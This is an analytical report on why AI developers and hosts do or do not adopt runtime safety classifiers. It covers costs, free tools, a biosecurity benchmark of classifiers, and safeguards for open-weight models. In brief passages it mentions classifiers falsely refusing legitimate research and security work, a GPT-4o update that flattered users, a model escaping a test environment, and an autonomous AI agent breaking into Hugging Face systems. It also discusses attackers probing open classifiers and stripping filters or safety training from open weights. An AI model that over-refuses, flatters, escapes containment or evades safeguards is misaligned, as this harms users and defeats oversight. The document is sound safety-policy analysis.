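Anthropic and OpenAI say they deployed classifiers because their safety frameworks called for it. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding protection when a model reaches a given threshold. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these plans and counts twelve companies that have one. All twelve plans include safeguards on deployed models, and nine set capability thresholds.

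A company writes its framework in advance, so it may commit to safeguards before it knows what they will cost. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, more than a year before Anthropic reported the cost of its first classifiers. Once a model reaches the framework's threshold, staff who want a classifier can point to a public promise, and managers who object to the cost have to explain why the company should break it.

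Of the nine companies in the index, all five with a framework have disclosed something about classifiers or filters, compared with only one of the four without a framework, Z.ai. This doesn't prove that frameworks cause adoption, since a company that already intends to protect its models is more likely to write a framework.

Frameworks also differ in how much they commit a company to. xAI mentions input and output filters in its framework but doesn't connect them to its danger thresholds, and it leaves itself room to release a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risks found in testing. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. In 2025, Anthropic's framework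 had a similar clause, and Google said in its own that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on what others did.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's classifier prevents little harm if attackers can use another developer's unprotected model. But the clauses give a company a respectable excuse to drop its classifier, as Amodei feared. None of the three companies appears to have used its clause to drop a weapons classifier.

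Developers have been less faithful to promises that would cost them more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models came too close to certain dangers. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it, so that the standard no longer covered theft by many of the company's own staff, and presumes that Anthropic couldn't meet the old version. Anthropic did meet its requirement for classifiers that same month.

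The sceptics are only partly right that cost rarely stops developers. These companies accepted a classifier that might raise serving costs by a quarter, but backed away from measures that would have been much more expensive or difficult. A classifier that raises serving costs by 1% is well within what they have shown they will pay.

### Money, lawsuits, governments and staff

Being unable to afford classifiers doesn't seem to explain why some developers leave them out, because the richest companies don't have the best ones, as far as outsiders can tell. Meta is one of the most profitable companies in the world, and xAI has raised billions of dollars, but both have disclosed much less than Anthropic. Google has far more money than Anthropic and was also less open about its weapons classifiers.

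A rich company may still object to a 24% overhead, however, because that takes up the same share of a serving budget whether the company is rich or poor. Cost was therefore a reasonable explanation for weak safeguards in 2025. It has been much less convincing since January 2026, when any large developer could read how to build a weapons classifier with an overhead of about 1%. If xAI still has weak filters, the more likely reason is that it sees little benefit in better ones.

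Lawsuits don't explain the pattern very well either. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and the index cites a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. If lawsuits were the main pressure, companies would probably say most about classifiers for self-harm and child safety. Their most detailed disclosures are about biological weapons, where there have been no victims to sue, but companies may still fear liability for a future attack. New laws can't easily explain the first deployments, because California's law on safety frameworks took effect only in January 2026, though European rules were already on the way in 2025.

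Government pressure became much stronger in 2026. In June, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that could lose the right to sell its best model has a strong reason of its own to add safeguards. That risk may have contributed to the strict cyber safeguards OpenAI introduced in July, although the company gives other reasons. In China, regulation seems to matter more than company policy, since the index attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to the rules they operate under.

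Staff numbers match the record better. Anthropic and OpenAI each list several safety research teams, while the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But a company hires safety researchers because it has already decided to take safety seriously, and that decision may explain both its staff numbers and its classifiers. Z.ai's answer suggests that a small team can build some kind of classifier, but it doesn't show how well the classifier works.

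Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. The three with the best-documented classifiers also have detailed frameworks, large research teams and some of the most capable models, so any of these could appear to be the cause. The index includes companies mainly because they were at or near the frontier. All of them are large, so the sample can't show whether the fixed cost of a classifier stops smaller developers from adopting one.

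Meta's case comes closest to testing the effect of cost alone, because Meta published its new framework three months after the cheap designs appeared. But several companies were updating their frameworks then, as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and Meta's framework doesn't give the date when the company first ran a misuse classifier on its own services.

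## Smaller developers and free safety tools

Small developers no longer have to build their own classifiers, because OpenAI, Mistral and others give theirs away. This removes much of the fixed cost, which was the main obstacle for the company in the earlier example with $1 million a year in serving costs. But a team still has to do a lot of work to use a free classifier. The free tools also deal mainly with ordinary content moderation, such as filtering hate speech, and there is little evidence that they stop people from getting help with weapons.

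### What is available

OpenAI's moderation service is probably the quickest to set up. It scores text and images for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content and illicit activity, according to Analytics Vidhya's tutorial *OpenAI Omni Moderation*. A developer that generates text with OpenAI's models can get the scores in the same request. The service is free, but OpenAI limits free-tier accounts to 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute, according to its *omni-moderation* page. The exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled at Anthropic averaged about 20,000 tokens, so checking one of that length would use up two minutes' allowance. The limits rise as a customer spends more with OpenAI.

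OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is the open-weight version of its Safety Reasoner. It reasons about whether a text breaks a policy the developer has written. It comes in two sizes, and the larger one fits on a single H100, a type of data-centre chip. Anyone may use or modify either model, including for profit.

Mistral, which has disclosed almost nothing about the safeguards on its own services, released a free classifier called Shieldstral in August 2026. It needs only one graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The classifier then computes a score from how strongly it favours each answer:

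s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Each z is the model's raw score for that answer. If the two scores are equal, s is 0.5, and if the score for "no" is higher by 2, s is about 0.12.

After a classifier flags content, somebody has to decide what to do about it. ROOST, a nonprofit that started in February 2025 with $28 million, gives away software for this step. Its Osprey tool, which the chat company Discord donated, looks for patterns of abuse and handles more than 50 million events a day at platforms such as Bluesky, a social network. Its other main tool, Coop, sorts flagged content into queues for human reviewers and sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. ROOST bought Coop's code from a startup in July 2025 and released version 1.0 in June 2026.

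### Labeled data or computation

To train a classifier in the traditional way, a developer collects thousands of examples, labels each as safe or unsafe, and repeats some of that work whenever the policy changes. A classifier that reads the policy at the time of use avoids this, but it has to process the policy and any reasoning it generates on every check.

Hosted prices give a rough idea of how much reading a policy and reasoning about it add to the cost of a check. modelcompare.dev's *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B* lists 11 companies that sell access to the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. One of them, Groq, charges $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. If each check uses 1,000 tokens for the policy, 1,000 for the exchange and 300 for the reasoning, a million checks would cost $240, with $75 going to reading the exchanges and $165 to reading the policy and reasoning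 about it.

Labeling 10,000 examples to train a classifier takes 167 hours at one a minute, and costs about $5,000 at $30 an hour. The extra computation needed without that classifier would cost as much only after about 30 million checks. A team with 100,000 exchanges a month would pay $24 a month in total, so labeling its own data to save money would make no sense. A company with a billion exchanges a month would pay an extra $165,000 a month, so it has good reason to train a classifier.

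A smaller developer may still have to train its own classifier to get the best results. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its free model, gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks.

Shieldstral avoids part of the trade-off because Mistral has already trained it. The paper *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes a training set of about 54 million examples, in which the same text often appears with several questions. This taught the model to judge a text against the question instead of simply recognising unsafe text. The model still reads the policy each time, but it answers with a single token.

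In Mistral's own tests, Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model both had an F1 score of 84.9% on ordinary text moderation. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On a test of how well the classifiers adapt to unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. Most small teams would probably value a faster answer more than a difference of about three points.

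### The work that remains

The team first needs a policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls writing a policy one of the biggest challenges developers face, because even experienced teams struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules. OpenAI published free policies on six topics, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges, as a starting point, but none covers biological weapons or cyberattacks.

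Next, the team has to choose how strict to be. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5, but the right value depends on the product. A team that uses gpt-oss-safeguard gets a verdict instead of a score, so it has to adjust strictness by rewriting the policy.

A small team needs test cases to find out what its safety classifier misses. To be 95% confident that the classifier catches at least 95% of attacks, the team must try 59 representative attacks and see it catch them all, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A team can find 59 examples of bullying in an afternoon, but few small companies employ anyone who could write examples for biological weapons, and researchers who have them are reluctant to share them. The team also has to repeat the test when it changes the policy, the classifier or the model.

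Connecting the classifier to the product takes engineering time. In the *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card, Mistral recommends asking about one policy per call. A team that checks both the prompt and the reply against six policies would make 12 calls per exchange, unless it asks only one broad question about whether the content is unsafe. Alex Garnett of Bluesky, host of Off Protocol's June 2026 podcast episode *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, got Coop running without trouble but found no complete guide to feeding a platform's content into it.

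Hardware is fairly cheap. Garnett estimated that Coop would cost about $10 a month to host after ROOST reduced its memory needs from 20 gigabytes to 8. Renting a chip around the clock to run Shieldstral would cost $365 a month at an assumed $0.50 an hour, so a team with little traffic would spend less by paying a host for each check by gpt-oss-safeguard. But gpt-oss-safeguard delays the reply while it reasons. OpenAI sometimes avoids this delay by running its own version in the background, so a harmful answer may reach the user before the check finishes.

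These computing bills are small compared with one engineer's wages. No published figures show how many hours a small AI developer spends on policies, integration and testing, so the total cost of using a free classifier is unknown.

### Kyodo's six reviewers

ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes how Kyodo, a messaging platform and not an AI developer, replaced its human review system. Kyodo's users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years. The company's in-house system could group reports only by user, and the backlog kept growing. Kyodo switched to Coop within two weeks of trying it.

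Kyodo pays $260 a month, all of it for servers and related services. ROOST estimates that this is 60% less than the alternatives. Six reviewers use the system. In one week, they and the software dealt with about 5,600 cases, and Coop handled 99 of them automatically because they matched known chatbots. In just under two weeks, Kyodo sent NCMEC 19 reports about child exploitation that ROOST believes the company would otherwise have missed. Coop's documentation was incomplete when Kyodo installed it, and volunteers from ROOST's community had to help the company fix errors.

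The reviewers' time probably costs far more than the servers. If each of the 5,500 remaining cases took one minute, the team would spend about 92 hours a week on them. At $20 an hour, that would cost nearly $8,000 a month, about 30 times the bill for running Coop.

Kyodo is limited evidence about adoption because it is a single success story that Coop's maker chose to publish. Kyodo also had reasons other than price to act, since children use the platform and American law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material that they know about. Most importantly, Kyodo already had a review system. So did another company, which serves tens of millions of people and estimates in ROOST's *Coop 1.0* that its yearly spending on safety tools fell by about 95%. Both companies replaced an existing tool with a cheaper one, which doesn't show that a company with no safeguards would install some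 because they became free.

Very small teams may not adopt even free safety tools. Garnett often talks to developers who want Bluesky to feature their new services, and he has found that two-person teams don't start with moderation.

### LatchBio's test on biology

When Mistral released Shieldstral, it published no results on biology tasks such as engineering viruses. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, therefore ran its own test within days. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* covers six free classifiers and 73 tasks. Thirty-three concealed a threat, such as a disguised pathogen genome, and 40 were routine research. The company pasted each task's data files into the text, ran each classifier three times and took the majority verdict. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy, while the other four used their built-in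 categories.

LatchBio reports both error rates for four of the six.

| Classifier | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold tested | 24% | More than 50% |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 9% | 12% |

A classifier that flagged tasks at random would flag the same share of threats as of routine tasks. Only Llama Guard 4 did better than chance, and with so few tasks its advantage falls just short of statistical significance. Shieldstral did worse than chance, scoring the threat higher in only 41% of random pairs of one threat and one routine task. Its scores averaged 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for routine tasks, so no threshold could have separated the two groups well.

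The classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming words. Five of the six refused a legitimate malaria project and a legitimate toolkit for editing *Salmonella*. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to routine research and only three times to threats. It caught most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained sequence files. When gpt-oss-safeguard reasoned about the threats, it classified them as harmless in 84% of runs. In one case, it classified a DNA construct as ordinary crop improvement without analysing the sequence that would have revealed the danger.

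These results are bad, but the test was unusually hard. The tasks come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built by a team that includes LatchBio staff. The team deliberately hid the threats in data files and avoided suspicious words, while the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen". A classifier that relies on wording would therefore do badly, though it might still stop somebody who asks plainly how to grow anthrax. The classifiers also had no software for analysing DNA, which a human expert would want for many of these tasks.

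The sample is also small. The 24% for gpt-oss-safeguard is eight threats out of 33, so its true rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%. LatchBio's summary figure of about 28% for Nemotron's overall accuracy also looks wrong, because the rates in the table imply about 52%.

The test also doesn't show that free classifiers are worse than the systems large developers use. Wintermute and colleagues ran the full benchmark on 16 combinations of model and agent software, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of threats, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than threats. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not from the models' own reasoning. Detecting concealed biological threats is evidently a problem for developers of every size, and a small developer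 can't solve it by downloading a classifier.

### Made for moderation

The categories in free tools show which harms their makers designed them to catch. Mistral's adaptability test covers 52 specific harms, one of which is weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's moderation service has a general category for illicit activity. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) states that OpenAI trained the models without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. A developer can write a policy against bioweapons for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the model may lack the biological knowledge to apply it.

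Private benefit helps explain this emphasis, but security is also a reason not to give away a good weapons classifier. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger warns that attackers can use open classifiers to develop ways around them. An attacker with a copy can test thousands of prompts without anyone noticing. Robert Trager of Oxford University replies that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so it is still useful to give developers tools that stop less determined ones. His argument is weaker for biological weapons than for ordinary moderation, because one determined attacker with a biological weapon could do enormous damage.

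Developers could give such a classifier only to organisations they trust. OpenAI does this with the free classifier for child sexual abuse material that it announced in November 2026. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must apply and show that it can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Restricting a weapons classifier in the same way would keep it from most attackers, but it would also exclude small teams that have nobody to review what it flags.

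The lack of a good free weapons classifier matters most to small companies that run capable open-weight models themselves, because companies that use a model through an API already get the developer's safeguards.

### What is known about adoption

No public survey shows how many small AI developers use runtime safeguards, and no study has isolated the effect of price on their decisions. Such a study would need to compare similar companies that faced different prices, or follow the same companies before and after a tool became free, while accounting for new laws and more capable models.

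Download counts are a poor substitute for data on adoption. The smaller model had 59,013 downloads in a month, according to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page, and the larger one had 5,595 in a month, according to an August copy of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page. These counts show interest in the tool, but they don't show whether anyone put it into service. Researchers download classifiers to test them, and one company's servers may download the same model many times.

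By September 2026, people and automated systems had copied Coop's code 20,107 times, but ROOST (2026) counts only 2,057 distinct copiers. Some of those were probably volunteers working on the software.

Downloads can also understate use. A company that pays a host to run gpt-oss-safeguard never downloads it, and one downloaded copy can check millions of messages. ROOST acknowledges in *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) that it doesn't know everyone who runs Coop.

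OpenAI's current moderation model, released in September 2024, is free, so the price of a classifier can no longer be what stops small developers from adding at least ordinary moderation. If a small developer still has no filter for hate speech, the likely reasons are the work of setting one up or a lack of interest.

### Free certificates and free DNA screening

Two older defenses also became free, with very different results. The first is web encryption. A site that encrypts its traffic with HTTPS needs a certificate proving that it controls its address. Most owners used to buy certificates and install them by hand. In December 2015, a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt began offering free ones to the public, with software that could obtain and renew them automatically.

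At that time, Firefox users loaded fewer than 40% of pages over HTTPS. Let's Encrypt reported that the share rose to 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. It had issued a billion certificates by then.

Price was only part of the reason. The company StartCom had offered free certificates for years before Let's Encrypt, but owners had to apply for and renew them by hand, and encryption spread slowly. Google also put pressure on site owners through its Chrome browser, which showed a "Not secure" label on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers from January 2017, and on all unencrypted pages from July 2018. Large sites, which account for much of the traffic, could always afford certificates, so some of the growth would have happened without free ones. These changes overlapped too much for the figures to show how much each contributed.

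The second defense is gene-synthesis screening, in which a company that makes DNA to order checks whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. By 2024, providers could use at least two free screening tools, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, but screening still did not become universal. Members of the main industry group, founded in 2009, promise to screen, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the market.

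The MIT study in which nearly all providers filled an order for 1918 flu took place in 2023. The free tools had had little time to spread by then, so the study mainly shows how weak screening was before them. In April 2024, the US government decided to require federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, which suggests it didn't expect free software to be enough. A presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing that policy.

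Site owners gained more from installing certificates than DNA providers gain from screening, which explains much of the difference. A certificate protected the site's own visitors and avoided a warning that might scare them away. Once the software was running, it needed little attention and never required the owner to turn a customer away. A DNA provider that screens orders mostly protects strangers. Even with free software, someone trained in biology has to examine each flagged order, and the provider may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't screen.

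A free harassment filter is closer to the certificate because it benefits the developer's own users, though the developer still needs a policy and people to review what the filter flags. A free weapons classifier would be closer to DNA screening. Small developers would be more likely to install either one if a company they depend on insisted, as Chrome in effect did with certificates. Bluesky already does something similar by asking developers who want a place in its app how they moderate content. It asks because its own users would see the results, so it has a reason to ask about harassment but much less reason to ask about pathogens.

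## Open-weight models and the companies that host them

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a free classifier to it, and some developers release one alongside the model. Price is therefore not the main obstacle, since whoever runs the model can still choose to leave the classifier out. Companies that host open-weight models are in a better position to add safeguards than the models' developers, but competition with other hosts gives them reasons not to.

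### Leaving out the filter

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that releasing a filter with an open-weight model can be valuable, but that people who have the model can trivially disable the filter. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all released such filters. A business that wants a well-behaved product may install one, but somebody who wants help with an attack has no reason to install a filter that would block it, even if the filter is free. People who have a model's weights can also undo its safety training, so built-in safeguards aren't permanent either.

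Developers also can't take back an open-weight release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

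The problem grows as open-weight models get better. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the best open-weight models it had tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and it is still somewhat larger for long, multi-stage attacks. So a strict safeguard on a closed model may delay an attacker by only about half a year, unless somebody also guards the open-weight models that catch up.

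### Who runs the largest models

Releasing a model is separate from hosting it, and users of the largest models depend heavily on hosts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to analysts cited by Outlook Business, few users are likely to run it on their own equipment because of the high computing costs.

The model is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the blog Interconnected, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take roughly 20 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, they would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. Few hobbyists would pay that, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could, and either might need the chips for only a few days.

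Hosts range from Amazon to networks of machines with many different owners. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, includes 13 developers that serve their own models, 11 large cloud services, six companies with their own chip designs and three decentralized networks. It leaves out services available only to businesses by private arrangement.

Developers have reasons to want other companies to host their models. US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so Moonshot may not have enough hardware to serve everyone who wants K3. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that releasing the weights lets such a company spread its influence anyway. The company can still sell its own service.

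### One probe for every host

A host has access to its customers' requests and the model's internal states, so it could run an activation probe with almost no extra computation.

Hosts could also share a probe. If two hosts run the same weights on the same text, the internal states are nearly identical, so a probe that works for one should work for the other. Hosts do adjust models to run faster, often by storing numbers less precisely, but the earlier research on varying precision suggests that this rarely changes how a probe classifies a prompt. If a probe costs $2 million a year to build, test and maintain, seven hosts sharing it would each pay about $286,000, and 20 would each pay $100,000. Sharing therefore reduces each host's fixed cost, which the falling price of computation has barely reduced.

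This argument is based on how probes work, and it could fail in practice for several reasons. Many customers ask hosts to run modified versions of a model, and a modification can shift the internal states enough that somebody has to retest or retrain the probe. In a cascade, each host would also need a second classifier to check what the probe flags. Attackers could get the same weights and look for weaknesses in private, which they can't do with a closed model. Publishing the probe would make that easier, so it would be safer to give it only to hosts, as OpenAI restricts its classifier for child sexual abuse material.

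Someone also has to organize the sharing, and the original developer is the obvious candidate because it knows the model best and may have a contract with every large host. K3's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026). Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models is above it.

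Moonshot could make a probe a condition of those agreements, but the terms reported so far are about money. Outlook Business describes Moonshot's efforts to get a share of revenue from large American cloud companies, and a revenue-sharing deal with Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT firm. A safeguard clause would also be only as effective as Moonshot's safeguards. The British and American governments' testing institutes examined K3 in July, before Moonshot had released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

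### What hosts promise, and what they would lose

Hosts restrict how customers may use their services. DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbids customers to use the company's service for anything illegal, fraudulent or deceptive, or to store or send malware. The company can suspend customers who break the rules. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Uses and Content Restrictions*, a summary of the terms of another host, Together AI, says that customers may not create harmful content or bypass safety filters.

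But a rule in a contract is not a runtime safeguard, and it does little unless the host looks for violations. DeepInfra's customers are often businesses with users of their own, and the terms make each customer responsible for those users. DeepInfra also promises to delete requests and answers as soon as it has processed them, except for records it needs to detect or investigate abuse.

That promise of privacy is compatible with a probe, which can score a request while the model is processing it, without the host storing anything. It's harder to reconcile with the slower checks that OpenAI runs across many conversations, because someone has to keep those conversations. A host that wanted such checks could probably use the exception for abuse, but keeping more data would make its promise less valuable to customers.

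A host that cares only about profit would weigh the same costs and benefits as a developer, but the amounts are likely to differ.

The computing bill is small but may matter more. Seven hosts were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, when Willison wrote on the day its weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Equal prices suggest close competition, though they don't show how much profit each host makes. If a host spends $95 on serving for every $100 it charges, a 1% overhead costs 95 cents, about a fifth of its $5 profit. The earlier 23.7% overhead would have cost $22.50, so the host would have lost money on every request.

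False refusals are probably the bigger worry, because a customer who leaves one K3 host for another gets the same model, often at the same price, and on a marketplace may hardly notice the change. Customers who leave Anthropic because of its classifiers have to give up Claude. Some sellers advertise to customers who would switch to avoid refusals. Alby, a reseller of open models, promises "no policy filter reading over your shoulder" and says its models are for lawful work such as fiction and security research. It adds that the companies running the models do some enforcement of their own.

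A host itself also probably benefits less from a safeguard than the model's developer does. If a criminal uses K3 in an attack, news reports may name Moonshot but not the company that owned the servers. Amazon has a reputation to protect and large business customers who would ask questions, but a small host that sells through a marketplace has little reputation to protect and few such customers. The hosts with the most to lose from a scandal are therefore the most likely to install a safeguard voluntarily, and anyone they turn away can go to the other hosts.

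Some people have good reasons to want an unfiltered model. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. The company's security staff wanted AI to help them sort through more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that during this emergency they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but got false refusals because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines.

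### What open-weight developers document

If hosts can't be counted on, the safeguards that a developer builds in before release matter more. Casper and colleagues checked how many developers describe such safeguards. Among organizations that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025, they selected the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October. They read the documentation for each organization's most-downloaded model or model family, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

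| Safeguard | Models, out of ten, whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | 6 |
| Testing the model after deliberately tampering with it | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

OpenAI is the only developer that reported testing what happens if somebody tampers with its model. The six in the top row is a generous count, because Alibaba and Google gave the subject one to three sentences each, and some of the developers described filtering at later stages of training, whereas the researchers expect filtering to hold up best if it starts at the beginning.

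The table shows only what developers documented, and the researchers stress that they may have done more. The researchers didn't judge whether the safeguards worked. They also left out ordinary filters, since companies use those with closed models too, so the table doesn't count the filter that a developer like IBM gives away with its models. Because the researchers chose one model per organization, the ten are not the ten most-downloaded models, but one prolific developer can't fill the list.

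Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. All but two of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model to people who might use it, and 75.2% of the 500 had something specifically about safety. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

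The researchers searched for keywords, so a card that merely warns that the model "may generate harmful content" can count, and the 75.2% is probably too high. The 21.2% may be too low, because it excludes the usage policy Alibaba has published for its Qwen models, which their cards and licences don't mention. Qwen makes up 19.2% of the sample, and including it would bring the share with a policy to about 40%. Many of the 500 models are small or variants of one another, and would be of little use to an attacker.

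A use policy is about the cheapest measure a developer can take, because somebody can copy one from another company in an afternoon. Most popular models still don't have one, so low cost alone isn't enough to get a measure adopted. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the model cards included about safety and governance. The developer's identity mattered much more, with Meta and Google writing more than most.

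The same study found a legal reason developers may have little influence over hosts. About 61% of the models use permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let anyone use the model for nearly any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence conflicts with a use policy and often overrides it. The developer of such a model also can't require a host to run a probe, whereas Moonshot could under the K3 licence.

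### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Filtering the training data doesn't depend on the host running a filter, because its effects stay with every copy of the model. It also takes little computation. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others in which filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. On a $100 million training run, that would be less than $1 million. The developer pays this once, while the total cost of a runtime safeguard with a 1% overhead grows as people use the model more.

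The larger drawback is the knowledge the model loses, since the filter in that experiment threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and a developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run. A filtered model can also still use dangerous material that a user gives it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence.

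Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, amid what AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as growing fears that autonomous AI could speed up cyberattacks. The company said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

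| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3 was. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training on top, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks. The result therefore doesn't show what filtering from the start of training would do. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the new model's general coding skill, which Moonshot had strong reasons to keep. The model scored 65.7% on one coding test, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

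This safeguard adds nothing to the cost of running the model, but it reduces the model's capability. Without it, Moonshot's model would have ranked first among the open-weight models in the company's own hacking test. Attackers lose less than the 9.5-point difference suggests, because they can download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. However, a K3.1 Pro without the safeguard would have been more useful to them than any model in the table. It was too late for Moonshot to reconsider by early November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could deploy the weights.

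Moonshot probably had reasons beyond the one it gave. The White House had accused it in July of using banned chips, K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment, and the company wanted deals with American cloud companies. It therefore had a good deal to gain from looking careful. The case fits the sceptics' view that developers adopt safeguards when the benefit rises, because nothing had made this safeguard cheaper.

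### Whether hosts should have a duty

The argument for requiring hosts to run safeguards is that they see the traffic, they are far fewer than the people who download models, and their controls still work if somebody has tampered with the model. Ansari (2026) makes the last point in *Beyond Training*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, and also draws on proposals that would have cloud companies verify who their customers are and keep records, as banks do. Fifteen of the 20 methods rely on technology that large companies already use. But Ansari finds this reassuring only if the host cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled, and rates none of the methods adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

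A duty to run probes would also change the hosts' incentives. At present, a host that installs a probe risks losing customers to a host that doesn't. If every host had to run a probe, a customer annoyed by a false refusal would gain less by switching. Such a requirement is the way out of Amodei's prisoner's dilemma, and hosts need it more than developers do because they all sell the same product. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has already extended its voluntary recommendations for developers to hosting services, but a host's competitors can ignore them.

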